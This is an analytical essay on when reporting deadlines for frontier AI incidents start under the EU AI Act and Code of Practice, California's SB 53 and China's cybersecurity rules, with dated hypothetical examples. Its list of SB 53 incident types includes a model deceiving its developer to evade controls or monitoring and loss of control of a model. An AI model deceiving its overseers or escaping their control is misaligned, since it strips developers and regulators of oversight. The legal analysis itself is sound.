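# When the deadline for reporting a frontier AI incident starts: knowledge and causation in EU, Californian and Chinese law

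## What starts a reporting deadline, and which laws set one for frontier AI developers?

An incident reporting duty obliges a company to tell a public authority about a harmful event, usually within a fixed number of hours or days. Such duties are older than AI. In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, explained its new rules on reporting cyberattacks and network failures and noted that the United States, the European Union, Australia and India already had similar compulsory reporting (reproduced in Huanqiu's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问*, 2025). The regulator gave the usual reason for such rules, that an authority told early can help keep the damage from spreading. California's legislature reasoned similarly when it passed SB 53, a statute on the most capable ("frontier") AI models (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

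The trigger of a reporting deadline is the fact or state of knowledge from which it counts. A fifteen-day deadline could count from an injury, from the phone call about the injury, or from the engineers' report on its cause, so the number of days alone does not determine when a report is due.

What starts the deadline matters more for an AI developer than for, say, a factory owner, who usually knows about an explosion immediately. Two or three contracts may separate the company that trained a model from the person who was hurt, and the company may hear of the injury long before it learns that its model was involved.

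### The companies between a model and its victim

The developer is the company that trained the model. SB 53 uses the term "frontier developer" for anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad, adaptable model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later training by the developer. EU law uses a broader term, "provider". Under the definitions that accompany artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A firm that has never trained a model can therefore be a provider if it sells, under its own name, a product that runs on another company's model.

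A firm like that is often an API customer, meaning that its software sends requests to the model through the developer's interface (API) and it builds its own product on the answers. A deployer is an organisation, such as a bank or an ambulance service, that uses an AI system in its own work, usually one it bought from someone else. A downstream modifier changes a model that another company trained, most often by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The victim may have no contract with any of them. Chinese law uses a broader term, network operator, for anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services over one, which can include firms in any of these roles.

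One company can fill several roles. A developer that runs its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks step by step, using software tools) on its own servers is both developer and deployer, so it can learn the facts of an incident without going through another company.

### The five parts of a reporting duty

A reporting duty has five parts: the event, what the company must know about it, how the harm must connect to the company's model, the time allowed, and the authority that receives the report. Only the knowledge and the connection directly define what starts the deadline, though the other three parts also affect it.

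In the EU, the reportable event is a "serious incident", meaning an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of several listed harms, including a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure such as a power grid. In California, it is a "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event. One of these, a model deceiving its own developer to get around the developer's controls, need not have harmed anyone or anything. The Chinese rules cover cybersecurity incidents in general and apply to AI companies because they run networks. A company can hardly know of an event in the legal sense before it knows enough to recognise one. For example, Woo and Chen (2026) explain in *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules* that one Chinese threshold for a reportable leak is the personal information of more than a million citizens. An operator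 that finds a leak on Monday may not learn until Thursday whether the leak exceeds that threshold.

Legislators use a verb to specify the knowledge that starts a deadline. SB 53 uses "discovering". Article 73 of the EU AI Act uses "becomes aware" and, where someone has died, also "suspects", which is a lower threshold. These verbs don't settle whose knowledge within the company counts, or what happens when the company could have found out and didn't. Lawyers distinguish actual knowledge, which is what people in the company actually knew, from constructive knowledge, which is what the law treats the company as knowing because a careful company would have found it out. If only actual knowledge counts, the deadline may never start for a company that never opens its complaints inbox.

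The rules differ in how strong a link between model and harm they require. Article 73 requires a report once the provider has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models, sets a looser test, that the model was directly or indirectly involved. SB 53 covers critical safety incidents "pertaining to" a developer's frontier models, but part of the reporting duty depends on its definition of catastrophic risk, which contains the stricter phrase "materially contribute". The Chinese rules require no link to a model because they cover harm to networks and data, whatever the cause.

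The time allowed ranges from one hour in some Chinese cases to 15 days in California and under Article 73. All of these rules let a company report before it has all the facts. Article 73 permits an incomplete initial report followed by a complete one, SB 53 permits amended reports, and Chinese operators may send the basic facts first and their analysis of the cause later. The main argument for starting the deadline late is that a company should not have to report before it understands what happened. These provisions weaken that argument, because the company can say in its first report that it does not yet understand.

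One incident can require reports to several authorities, each with a deadline that starts separately. Article 73 reports go to the market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, in the member states where the incident occurred. California's Office of Emergency Services must accept reports from the public as well as from developers, so it may learn of an incident before the developer has reported or even noticed it. A dated report from a member of the public would show that someone outside the company could already see the problem, though it would not prove that the developer knew.

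### One incident, five moments

The day a company "found out about the incident" could mean at least five different days. Suppose an ambulance service uses a program that ranks emergency calls by urgency. A software firm sells the program, which it built on a developer's model accessed through the API. The dates below are invented, and each entry shows when a 15-day deadline would end if it started at that moment.

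- 2 March, the harm occurs. The program ranks a stroke as a routine call, the ambulance comes two hours late, and the patient suffers lasting brain damage. The deadline would end on 17 March.
- 6 March, a first signal arrives. A dispatcher writes to the developer's public safety address that a call-ranking tool, which she thinks runs on its model, has been treating urgent calls oddly. She mentions no patient, and a contractor files the message as product feedback. The deadline would end on 21 March.
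- 13 March, the developer learns of the harm. Someone on its safety team reads a news story about the patient, which blames "AI software" and names no company. The deadline would end on 28 March.
- 24 March, the developer learns that its model played a part. The software firm confirms that its program sent this call to the developer's model. The deadline would end on 8 April.
- 7 April, the developer establishes a probable link. Its engineers replay the stored request, and the model ranks the call as routine again and again. Until then the mistake might equally have come from the software firm's own code, or from a dispatcher who typed the symptoms wrongly. The deadline would end on 22 April.

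On the same facts, the earliest and latest of these deadlines are 36 days apart. A deadline counted from the harm expires a week before the developer learns that its model played any part, and one counted from the dispatcher's message expires three days before. The developer could meet either deadline only by investigating faster than it did or by reporting every injury in which its model might conceivably have played a part. A legislator may want faster investigations, but a regulator with a small staff probably does not want all those reports.

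Starting the count from the probable link has the opposite problem. Each week the engineers spend on their analysis delays the deadline by a week, and a company in no hurry to report has no reason to replay the stored request quickly. Starting from the news story of 13 March falls between the two but is still awkward. The deadline would be 28 March, four days after the software firm confirms the connection and ten days before the engineers have their result, so the developer would have to report based on a suspicion.

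The order of the moments can change too. When a developer's monitoring catches one of its agents inside someone else's server, the developer knows immediately that the model was involved but may learn only later whether anyone was harmed. Different companies also reach the same moment on different days. The ambulance service probably knew about the patient by the evening of 2 March, and the software firm knew all along whose model it was using. This matters because the Article 73 deadline runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware.

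(A single injury like this one would probably not be reportable in California, where most of the listed events are far graver. The dates are the point of the example.)

### The rules and their dates

Four sets of rules bear most directly on frontier AI developers. Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable class, but does not specify a number of days for reporting. The Code of Practice sets deadlines in days for companies that have signed it. Article 73 imposes a separate duty on providers of high-risk AI systems, a class that covers listed sensitive uses such as ranking emergency calls. SB 53 applies in California. The Chinese wording in the table comes from an unofficial translation, China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*.

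| Rules | Who reports | To whom | Time allowed | Trigger words | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The European Commission's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Article 55: no fixed number. Code: tiers by severity, such as 2 days for critical infrastructure | Article 55: "without undue delay". Code: awareness of the model's "involvement" | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
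| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | 15 days at most; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | "becomes aware of the serious incident" | Original date 2 August 2026; high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | 15 days; 24 hours in imminent danger | "within 15 days of discovering" | 1 January 2026 |
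| China, cybersecurity incident measures | Network operator | For most operators, the provincial cyberspace authority | 4 hours for most operators, 1 or 2 for some | "upon becoming aware of the incident" | 1 November 2025 |

Two of the entries under trigger words need qualification. The 15 days in Article 73 are an outer limit, and the provider must report "immediately" once it has established the causal link or its reasonable likelihood. A provider that works out the cause on the third day therefore cannot wait another twelve days to report. Law firms disagree about whether the Chinese rules specify when the time limits start. Bird & Bird's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China* (2025) states that the limits run from when the operator discovers or becomes aware of the incident, whereas Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures*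 describes the measures as silent on the point and awareness as the likely reading.

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them, for instance by requesting information or recalling a model, began only on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In the year between, a developer could be required to report an incident, but the Commission had no power to compel the report. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance. Signing the Code is voluntary, and a developer may show compliance by other means. For a developer that has not signed, the Act's reporting deadline is set by Article 55, which does not specify a number of days.

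Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force and moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Since Article 73 binds only the providers of high-risk systems, it should have little practical effect before the first of those dates. Its wording still matters now because it specifies what "reasonable likelihood" refers to and is the only one of the four texts that expressly mentions a deployer's awareness.

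California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued its measures on 11 September 2025, and they took effect on 1 November. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) describes this timetable and the thresholds for reporting. The Chinese measures apply to an American or European developer if it operates a network or provides online services in China.

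New York's RAISE Act, another state law on frontier models, allows 72 hours for reporting, according to a comparison of such laws in *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Congress has passed no federal equivalent. India's computer emergency response team has set a six-hour deadline for reporting AI-related security incidents, according to The Indian Express' *CERT-In sets six-hour reporting deadline for AI security incidents*.

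## When does the EU deadline start for the provider of a general-purpose model?

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider reports mainly to the Commission's AI Office.

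The provision sets no number of days. It also has no verb like "discovers" or "becomes aware", so it does not specify what the provider must know before a delay begins to count. A provider can't report an incident it has never heard of, but beyond that the word "undue" leaves a lot of room for argument. The provider can probably take a day to check whether a complaint is genuine, but probably not a month to produce a complete technical explanation, at least if people are still at risk. Article 55 also requires providers to "keep track of" incidents, so a provider that never looks for them may breach it before any reporting deadline has started.

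The Act also defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, meaning finished products, and not for the models inside them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) extend the definition to any incident or malfunction of a model that directly or indirectly leads to one of the listed harms. They also add serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces). The provider of a model therefore needs to find out both that something bad happened and that its model played a part. It learns both at once when it discovers that the weights were stolen, but it might learn of a power outage a week before it learns that its model contributed. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission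 will base its enforcement on them.

### The four limits in the Code of Practice

For companies that sign the Code of Practice, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, supply the numbers that Article 55 lacks. Measure 9.3 of the Code's safety chapter sets a limit for each type of harm:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
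- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights

All four limits run from the day the signatories "become aware of the involvement of their model in the incident", even if they already knew about the harm. A signatory that reads about a power outage on Monday, and learns on Friday that its model was running the grid software, has until Sunday to report it.

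Under Measure 9.3, a company must report if its model's involvement led to the harm, or if it establishes or suspects with reasonable likelihood that the model caused the harm. The clause "establish or suspect with reasonable likelihood" affects only whether the company must report. The deadline depends on when the company became aware of the model's involvement.

Often the company will suspect the cause and learn of the involvement on the same day. The start of the deadline is less clear when a company knows its model was in use but doesn't know whether the model did any damage. For example, its records might show that the grid program was sending requests to the model throughout the night of the outage. If "involvement" just means taking part, the deadline has started. Commitment 9 of the Code, which contains Measure 9.3, gives this reading some support because it mentions a model's "degree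 of involvement", which suggests that a small part is still involvement. But Measure 9.3 is about involvement that "led to" the harm, so one could also argue that a company isn't aware of involvement until it at least suspects a causal link. The Code's glossary defines neither "aware" nor "involvement".

A cautious signatory would plan for the earlier date. If the model did lead to the outage, the company had to file a report regardless of what it believed at the time, and it could discover afterwards that the deadline had passed while its engineers were still working. The Code's recitals also say it should be interpreted in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risks, which early reports serve better than late ones. An early start shouldn't overwhelm the AI Office with reports, because a company whose model was merely present, and which has no good reason to suspect it,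 doesn't have to report when the two days are up.

The Code's time limits apply "save in exceptional circumstances", but it gives no examples. The phrase appears next to the time limits, so it seems to excuse a late report but not a failure to report. A cyberattack that shut down the company's own network might qualify, but slow internal approvals shouldn't. Article 55 has no matching exception, so even in exceptional circumstances a company must report without undue delay.

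The initial report does not require an explanation of the cause. Measure 9.2 lists nine items of information, and the initial report needs only seven of them:

- the dates of the incident
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the available evidence of its involvement
- what the company has done or plans to do
- what it recommends the authorities do

The other two items, an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns from the company's monitoring, can come later. If the company lacks some of the information, it says so in the report. It must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

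Under the Code, an incident counts as "resolved" once the signatory has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, where it can, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The 60 days therefore start only when the company has taken these measures, so a slow company gets a later final deadline. The four-weekly reports reduce this problem, since the AI Office can at least see that the work is taking a long time.

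### The two timers of Article 73

The Code has the same limits of 2, 10 and 15 days as Article 73 but counts them from a different moment. Article 73 does not bind the provider of a model as such.

Article 73(2) sets two deadlines. The provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of a link. It must also report within 15 days of when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the serious incident. The earlier deadline applies, so a provider can't postpone its report indefinitely by investigating slowly.

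The Code has no such duty to report immediately. A signatory that fully understands a death on the first day can wait until the tenth day to report it and still comply with Measure 9.3. It is less clear whether waiting complies with Article 55, because nine days of inaction look like undue delay and, under the Code's objectives, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

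The wording changes with the type of harm. For a death, Article 73(4) requires a report as soon as the provider or the deployer suspects a causal relationship, and no later than 10 days after awareness. Suspicion is a much lower threshold than reasonable likelihood. If a hospital suspects that a diagnostic program caused a patient's death, the duty to report may start immediately, before anyone at the company that makes the program has formed a view. For critical infrastructure, and for breaches of law that harm people across several member states, Article 73(3) requires a report immediately and within two days of awareness, without referring to a causal link.

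The phrase "where applicable" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the deployer's awareness starts the provider's deadline, in which case the provider might be late before it has heard of the incident. Or it could cover only cases in which the deployer has to report in the provider's place because it can't reach the provider. The second reading seems fairer to me, though the text does not require it.

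### Can a provider be aware of a serious incident before it suspects its own system?

Read literally, the definition suggests that knowing about the harm alone does not start the deadline. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction *of an AI system* that leads to a listed harm. Someone who reads about a power outage and has no reason to think software was involved is aware of the outage but not of a serious incident. The opposite reading would also be odd, because every company that sells grid software in the affected country would face a deadline after every major outage.

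But if awareness requires knowledge of the link, the 15-day limit would have almost no effect. By then the provider would already have established the link, and Article 73(2) would require it to report immediately. The words "in any event" also suggest that the limit applies even if the provider has not finished its analysis. And the same paragraph describes the provider looking for a link between its system and "the serious incident", which only makes sense if the provider can know about the incident before it finds the link.

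A middle position, which avoids both problems, is that the provider becomes aware when it knows of the harm and has some concrete reason, such as a customer's complaint, to think that its system may have contributed. It then has up to 15 days to investigate, but must report sooner if it finds that the link is likely. Both time limits then have an effect, which is a decent reason to prefer this reading, but no court has decided the point.

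The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes, in a passage on critical infrastructure, a provider who learns both that an operator has reported a severe disruption and that the provider's AI system caused it. Knowledge of the disruption alone is not enough in that passage. Elsewhere, the Commission allows for more uncertainty. A disruption has to be irreversible to count as a serious incident, but the Commission wants an initial report even if the provider can't tell after two days whether it is. So a provider can apparently be "aware of the serious incident" while one part of the definition is still in doubt. It would be strange to allow doubt about whether the damage is permanent but require certainty about the cause.

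The draft has little detail on the deadlines themselves. The Commission's summary of them mentions only the provider's awareness and omits the causal link, although the passage on irreversible damage refers to the "provider/deployer". Article 73(5) of the Act says a provider *may* send an incomplete report where that is necessary to report on time, whereas the draft says it *should*. Under the draft, deployers are also expected to alert the provider within 24 hours of identifying a serious incident.

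Article 73(7) required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, on 26 September, and took comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins reported that the final version should apply from 2 August 2026. At the end of May 2026, however, the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) still offered only the draft, and no final version seems to have followed. The guidance is less urgent now that the high-risk duties have been postponed. Even a final version may be of little use to providers of general-purpose models, because the draft expressly excludes the Article 55 duty and refers them to the Code.

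### A power outage, date by date

Suppose a grid operator uses a software firm's program to balance its network. The program runs on a model from a separate developer, which has signed the Code.

- On 1 March the news reports a power outage that destroyed a large transformer.
- On 6 March the software firm writes to the developer, names the model, and blames it for disconnecting the wrong lines.
- On 9 March the developer's logs make it likely that a mistaken answer from the model led to the outage.

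The example includes a transformer because the two-day limits cover only irreversible disruption, and an ordinary outage ends when the power comes back. The Commission's draft counts the destruction of specialised equipment as irreversible if replacements are not readily available.

Under the Code, the news on 1 March does not start the deadline, because the developer does not yet know that its model was involved. If the software firm's message is enough for awareness, the initial report is due on 8 March. If the developer becomes aware only when its logs support the claim, the report is due on 11 March. A customer's accusation may be wrong, and customers have an interest in blaming someone else's model, which favours the later date. The argument for the earlier date is that the developer could have checked its logs on the day the message arrived.

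For Article 73, suppose instead that the developer sold the grid program under its own name, making it the provider of a high-risk system, and that the message of 6 March came from the grid operator. The table gives the latest date for the initial report, counted in calendar days with no adjustment for weekends. The last two columns show the result if the same events had caused a death or only serious property damage.

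| Text, and the moment of awareness | Irreversible outage | Death | Property damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55 alone | No fixed date | No fixed date | No fixed date |
| Code, aware from the message of 6 March | 8 March | 16 March | 21 March |
| Code, aware from the logs of 9 March | 11 March | 19 March | 24 March |
| Article 73, aware from the news of 1 March | 3 March | 6 March | 9 March |
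| Article 73, aware from the message of 6 March | 8 March | 6 March | 9 March |
| Article 73, aware from the logs of 9 March | 11 March | 6 March | 9 March |

For the outage, the possible deadlines under Article 73 run from 3 to 11 March, a wide range for a two-day limit. On 3 March the developer had no idea that its program was involved. It could meet that deadline only by reporting every outage in any country where it had customers. The grid operator knew about the outage as soon as it began, so the deadline would also end by 3 March if the operator's awareness counted as the developer's.

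The moment of awareness makes no difference here for the death or the property damage, because the duty to report immediately applies before the outer limits expire. After the message of 6 March, the developer suspects a link, which is enough to trigger that duty for the death. The logs of 9 March make a link reasonably likely, which is enough for the property damage. The outer limits would matter if the developer were slower. Had it not checked its logs until 25 March, a report on the property damage would have been due on 16 March, counting from the news, or on 21 March, counting from the message. If awareness required a likely link, no deadline would have started until 25 March, and the developer would have gained more than two weeks by not checking its logs sooner.

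Without the Code, Article 55 sets no fixed deadline, only a standard that is open to dispute. By 9 March the developer has little excuse for waiting longer, and the Commission could argue that the developer should have sent a short first report on 6 March.

If the developer sends its initial report under the Code on 8 March, its first intermediate report is due by 5 April. If it resolves the incident on 1 May, the final report is due by 30 June.

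The Article 73 rows may not apply, because under the Commission's draft nobody would owe an Article 73 report about this outage. Providers of high-risk systems for electricity, gas, water and similar sectors would report only violations of fundamental rights, since other EU laws already require reports about disruptions. One of these, the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity, requires an early warning within 24 hours of awareness and a fuller notification within 72. But the draft seems to go further than the Act. Article 73(9) limits the duty for providers that are *themselves* subject to equivalent reporting laws, and a firm that only sells software to a grid operator may not be. The Code has no such exception, so a developer that has signed it would still have two days to report.

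The high-risk duties for grid software start on 2 December 2027, the earlier of the two postponed dates. Mondaq's *Commission Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-risk AI Systems* includes critical infrastructure among the uses covered from that date.

### What the reporting forms ask for

The European Commission has published separate templates for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. The high-risk template, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), is still a draft. It has separate fields for the date of the incident, the date and time of its detection, and the "Manufacturer awareness date of reportability", presumably the day the provider realised that it had to report. The Commission evidently expects these dates to differ, but the form does not specify which of them starts the deadline. If the deadline starts on the awareness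 date, a provider that takes a week to recognise that an incident is reportable gets an extra week to report it.

The form makes early reporting less risky by addressing much of the worry that reporting a suspicion amounts to a confession. A provider can close a case with a final report explaining why the incident was not reportable. The form also ends with a statement that submitting it is not a conclusion that the AI system caused or contributed to the incident.

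The Commission published the template for general-purpose models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The template's fields follow the Code's list of information, which includes the incident's start and end dates but not the date the company became aware of its model's involvement, even though all four of the Code's reporting deadlines run from that date. If the template keeps to the list, the AI Office can't tell from a completed form whether the report was on time. act legal adds that one would expect a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. A company that wants to prove it reported on time would do well to add the awareness date and a sentence on what it learned that day.

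Providers send these reports through EU SEND, a secure platform, as the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explain.

### Providers that did not sign the Code

The signatory list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the reporting limits. In September 2026 neither Meta nor the Chinese developer DeepSeek was on the list.

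A provider that does not sign the Code has only Article 55 to follow, and must show the AI Office by other means how it complies. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the provider compares its own measures with those in the Code. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

The Code's deadlines will probably matter to non-signatories too. A non-signatory could set its own rule, for instance 15 days from when its engineers confirm the cause, but it would have to explain to the Commission why that counts as "without undue delay" when its competitors report some incidents within two days of learning that their model was involved. It might be able to justify the rule, for example by showing that it routinely sends informal warnings much earlier. If it fails, the Commission can now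 fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For signatories, the Commission will focus on whether they follow the Code, and it may reduce a fine for commitments they have carried out.

The Commission can also approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a binding measure that would give the code general validity across the EU. If it approved this Code that way, the four limits, and the rule that they run from awareness of involvement, would apply whether or not a provider had signed.

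## When has a developer "discovered" an incident under California's SB 53?

Both reporting deadlines in section 22757.13(c) of SB 53 run from a discovery. The 15 days for a report to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) count from "discovering the critical safety incident". The 24-hour limit applies if the developer "discovers" that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The official text, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lists four types of critical safety incident:

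- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, meaning roughly a disaster with more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

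The first three types require actual harm, which can delay discovery by months. Suppose a developer finds on 1 May that someone has stolen its weights. The theft alone is not a critical safety incident, so the developer has not yet discovered one. If the thieves use the model in an attack that injures someone on 1 July, the 15 days start that day at the earliest, and later if the developer learns of the injury later. A signatory of the EU's Code of Practice would have had five days to report the theft itself. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the narrowing of some incident types to those that actually result in harm among the late changes to the bill.

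The 24-hour deadline also applies only to a critical safety incident. A model that has escaped its developer's control but hasn't yet hurt anyone usually doesn't qualify, however dangerous it looks, unless it also deceived the developer. If a developer discovers an incident on 1 May and realises on 6 May that more people are in imminent danger, the 24 hours presumably start on 6 May, although the clause doesn't specify the starting point.

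### No official definition

SB 53 defines twelve terms, but "discover" is not one of them. As of August 2026, Cal OES's public reporting page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, did not define it either. The page linked to the reporting portal and reproduced the provision on regular summaries of catastrophic risk, but it did not reproduce or explain the incident deadlines.

The statute requires the reporting mechanism to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. This list omits the date of discovery, which is also a weakness of the EU's list of information for general-purpose models.

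It is also unclear who would define "discovering". The reporting section expressly lets Cal OES adopt regulations only to designate equivalent federal rules. A developer could choose to follow a designated rule, and the federal trigger would then in effect replace "discovering" for that developer. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invites public comments on only three of the statute's definitions, "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which the department has to review each year. A definition of "discovering" would therefore have to come from the Legislature or from a court deciding an enforcement case. Lawmakers may have another reason to amend the statute, since OpenAI called in August 2026 for an amendment to expand its safeguards, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*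 (Chen, 2026).

SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, but some summaries count from the incident itself. The Assembly committee's synopsis gives the deadline as "within 15 days of the incident", and a law firm's summary, Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, does the same. On that reading, a developer that first heard of an injury 20 days after it happened would already be late. California courts do consult committee analyses when a statute is ambiguous, but this one is poor evidence for counting from the incident, because a few pages after the synopsis it correctly describes the duty as 15 days from "discovering".

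### The event, the facts or the legal label?

On the broadest reading, a developer discovers a critical safety incident when it learns that the event has happened, even if it can't yet tell whether the event meets the legal definition. On a narrower reading, the 15 days would start only when the developer concludes that it does.

The provision on amended reports gives the broad reading some support, because it suggests that the Legislature expected some first reports to be incomplete. The Legislature also emphasised in the statute's findings that authorities should hear promptly about "ongoing and emerging risks", and under section 5 of the bill, courts must interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. A developer that finds within the 15 days that the event doesn't qualify owes no report, which reduces the burden of an early start.

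A developer's report must give the reasons why the incident qualifies. Supporters of the narrow reading can cite this requirement, since a developer can't give those reasons before it has worked them out. But it has 15 days from discovery to do so. Members of the public use the same reporting mechanism and must also give reasons, even though they will rarely have the evidence to be certain.

The narrow reading would also give a developer a reason to delay deciding whether an incident meets the definition. One element of the fourth type, "materially increased catastrophic risk", is a matter of judgement, and the developer decides when to make that judgement. If its lawyers took two months to agree that a deceptive model met the definition, the 15 days would start only then.

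It makes more sense to ask when the developer knew the facts that make the event a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone had labelled it one. For a loss of control, the developer must know that people had lost control of the model, that someone was hurt, and that the loss of control caused the injury. How close the causal link must be is a separate question. This test fits the wording of the clause, which requires discovery of "the critical safety incident" rather than of any event that might become one. It also prevents a slow legal department from postponing the deadline. The test works less well for deceptive models, because people who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether catastrophic risk has materially increased.

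The wording of the 24-hour rule offers a little more support. That rule applies when a developer "discovers *that*" an incident poses an imminent risk, so the developer must have reached a conclusion about the danger. The 15-day rule has no "that", though the Legislature could have written "discovering that an event is a critical safety incident". This is weak evidence, since the difference is a single word.

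### What if a careful developer would have found out sooner?

California law has a long tradition of treating people as having discovered what they should have discovered, even if they did not actually know it. This tradition comes mainly from limitation periods, the time limits for bringing a lawsuit, which in many cases start only when the injured person discovers the grounds for a claim.

The leading case is *Jolly v. Eli Lilly* (1988). The plaintiff's mother had taken DES, a drug prescribed during pregnancy, and the daughter later needed major surgery. By 1978 she suspected she had been wronged, but she couldn't find out which company had made the drug. She sued in 1981, after another decision allowed plaintiffs to sue several manufacturers without identifying the right one. The California Supreme Court held that she was too late because the limitation period, then one year, began when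 she suspected or should have suspected wrongdoing. From then on, she had to "go find the facts" rather than wait for them.

Under that approach, SB 53's 15-day period would start when a developer has good reason to suspect a critical safety incident. An unopened alert or an unread complaint could be enough. But the statute that set the one-year limit in *Jolly* did not mention discovery. Courts had developed the discovery rule themselves, so the court in *Jolly* was not interpreting the word "discover".

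Other California statutes use "discover" or "discovery", but they support different readings of SB 53. The limitation period for fraud starts at "the discovery, by the aggrieved party, of the facts constituting the fraud", and courts have long held that a person discovers a fraud when they learn enough to make a reasonable person investigate. So "discovery" on its own can include what someone should have found out. The medical malpractice statute states this explicitly. Its one-year period starts when the plaintiff discovers the injury or "through the use of reasonable diligence should have discovered" it. A developer could argue that the Legislature deliberately left those words out of SB 53, since it has used them elsewhere.

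Limitation periods also have a different purpose, which is to protect defendants from old claims. A plaintiff who starts to suspect something still has a year or more to investigate before filing, whereas a developer would have 15 days to report and could be penalised for missing the deadline. A court may be reluctant to punish a company for failing to report an incident that nobody there knew about. The counterargument is that a developer controls most of the evidence about its own models, so a rule based purely on actual knowledge would favour developers that don't look for incidents.

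A later decision makes the *Jolly* approach less harsh. In *Fox v. Ethicon Endo-Surgery* (2005), a patient sued her surgeon after an operation went wrong and learned only during the lawsuit that a surgical stapler might have malfunctioned. The California Supreme Court held that the time limit for her claim against the stapler's manufacturer started when a reasonable investigation would have revealed a factual basis for that claim, even if the time limit for suing the surgeon had started earlier. By analogy, a developer that hears about an injury but has every reason to blame something else would not have discovered its model's role if a reasonable investigation at that point would not have revealed it.

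California's data-breach statute, section 1798.82 of the Civil Code, is in some ways a closer comparison because it also requires companies to disclose bad news. Since 1 January 2026, under an amendment passed in 2025, businesses that hold Californians' personal information must notify the people affected by a breach within 30 calendar days of "discovery or notification of the data breach". The statute doesn't define discovery either, but it allows extra time to determine the scope of the breach and restore the system, so a business can evidently discover a breach before it knows how much data it has lost. That supports an early start to the reporting period under SB 53, which has no such extension and relies on amended reports instead.

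The data-breach statute differs from SB 53 in two ways that a developer's lawyers would raise. It covers information that an unauthorised person has taken or "is reasonably believed" to have taken, so the Legislature wrote the lower standard of proof into the duty. It also mentions "notification" separately from discovery, which might suggest that a warning from outside is not a discovery. The second argument seems weak for SB 53, because in ordinary English people discover things by reading letters, and a developer can learn as much from a convincing hospital letter as from its own logs.

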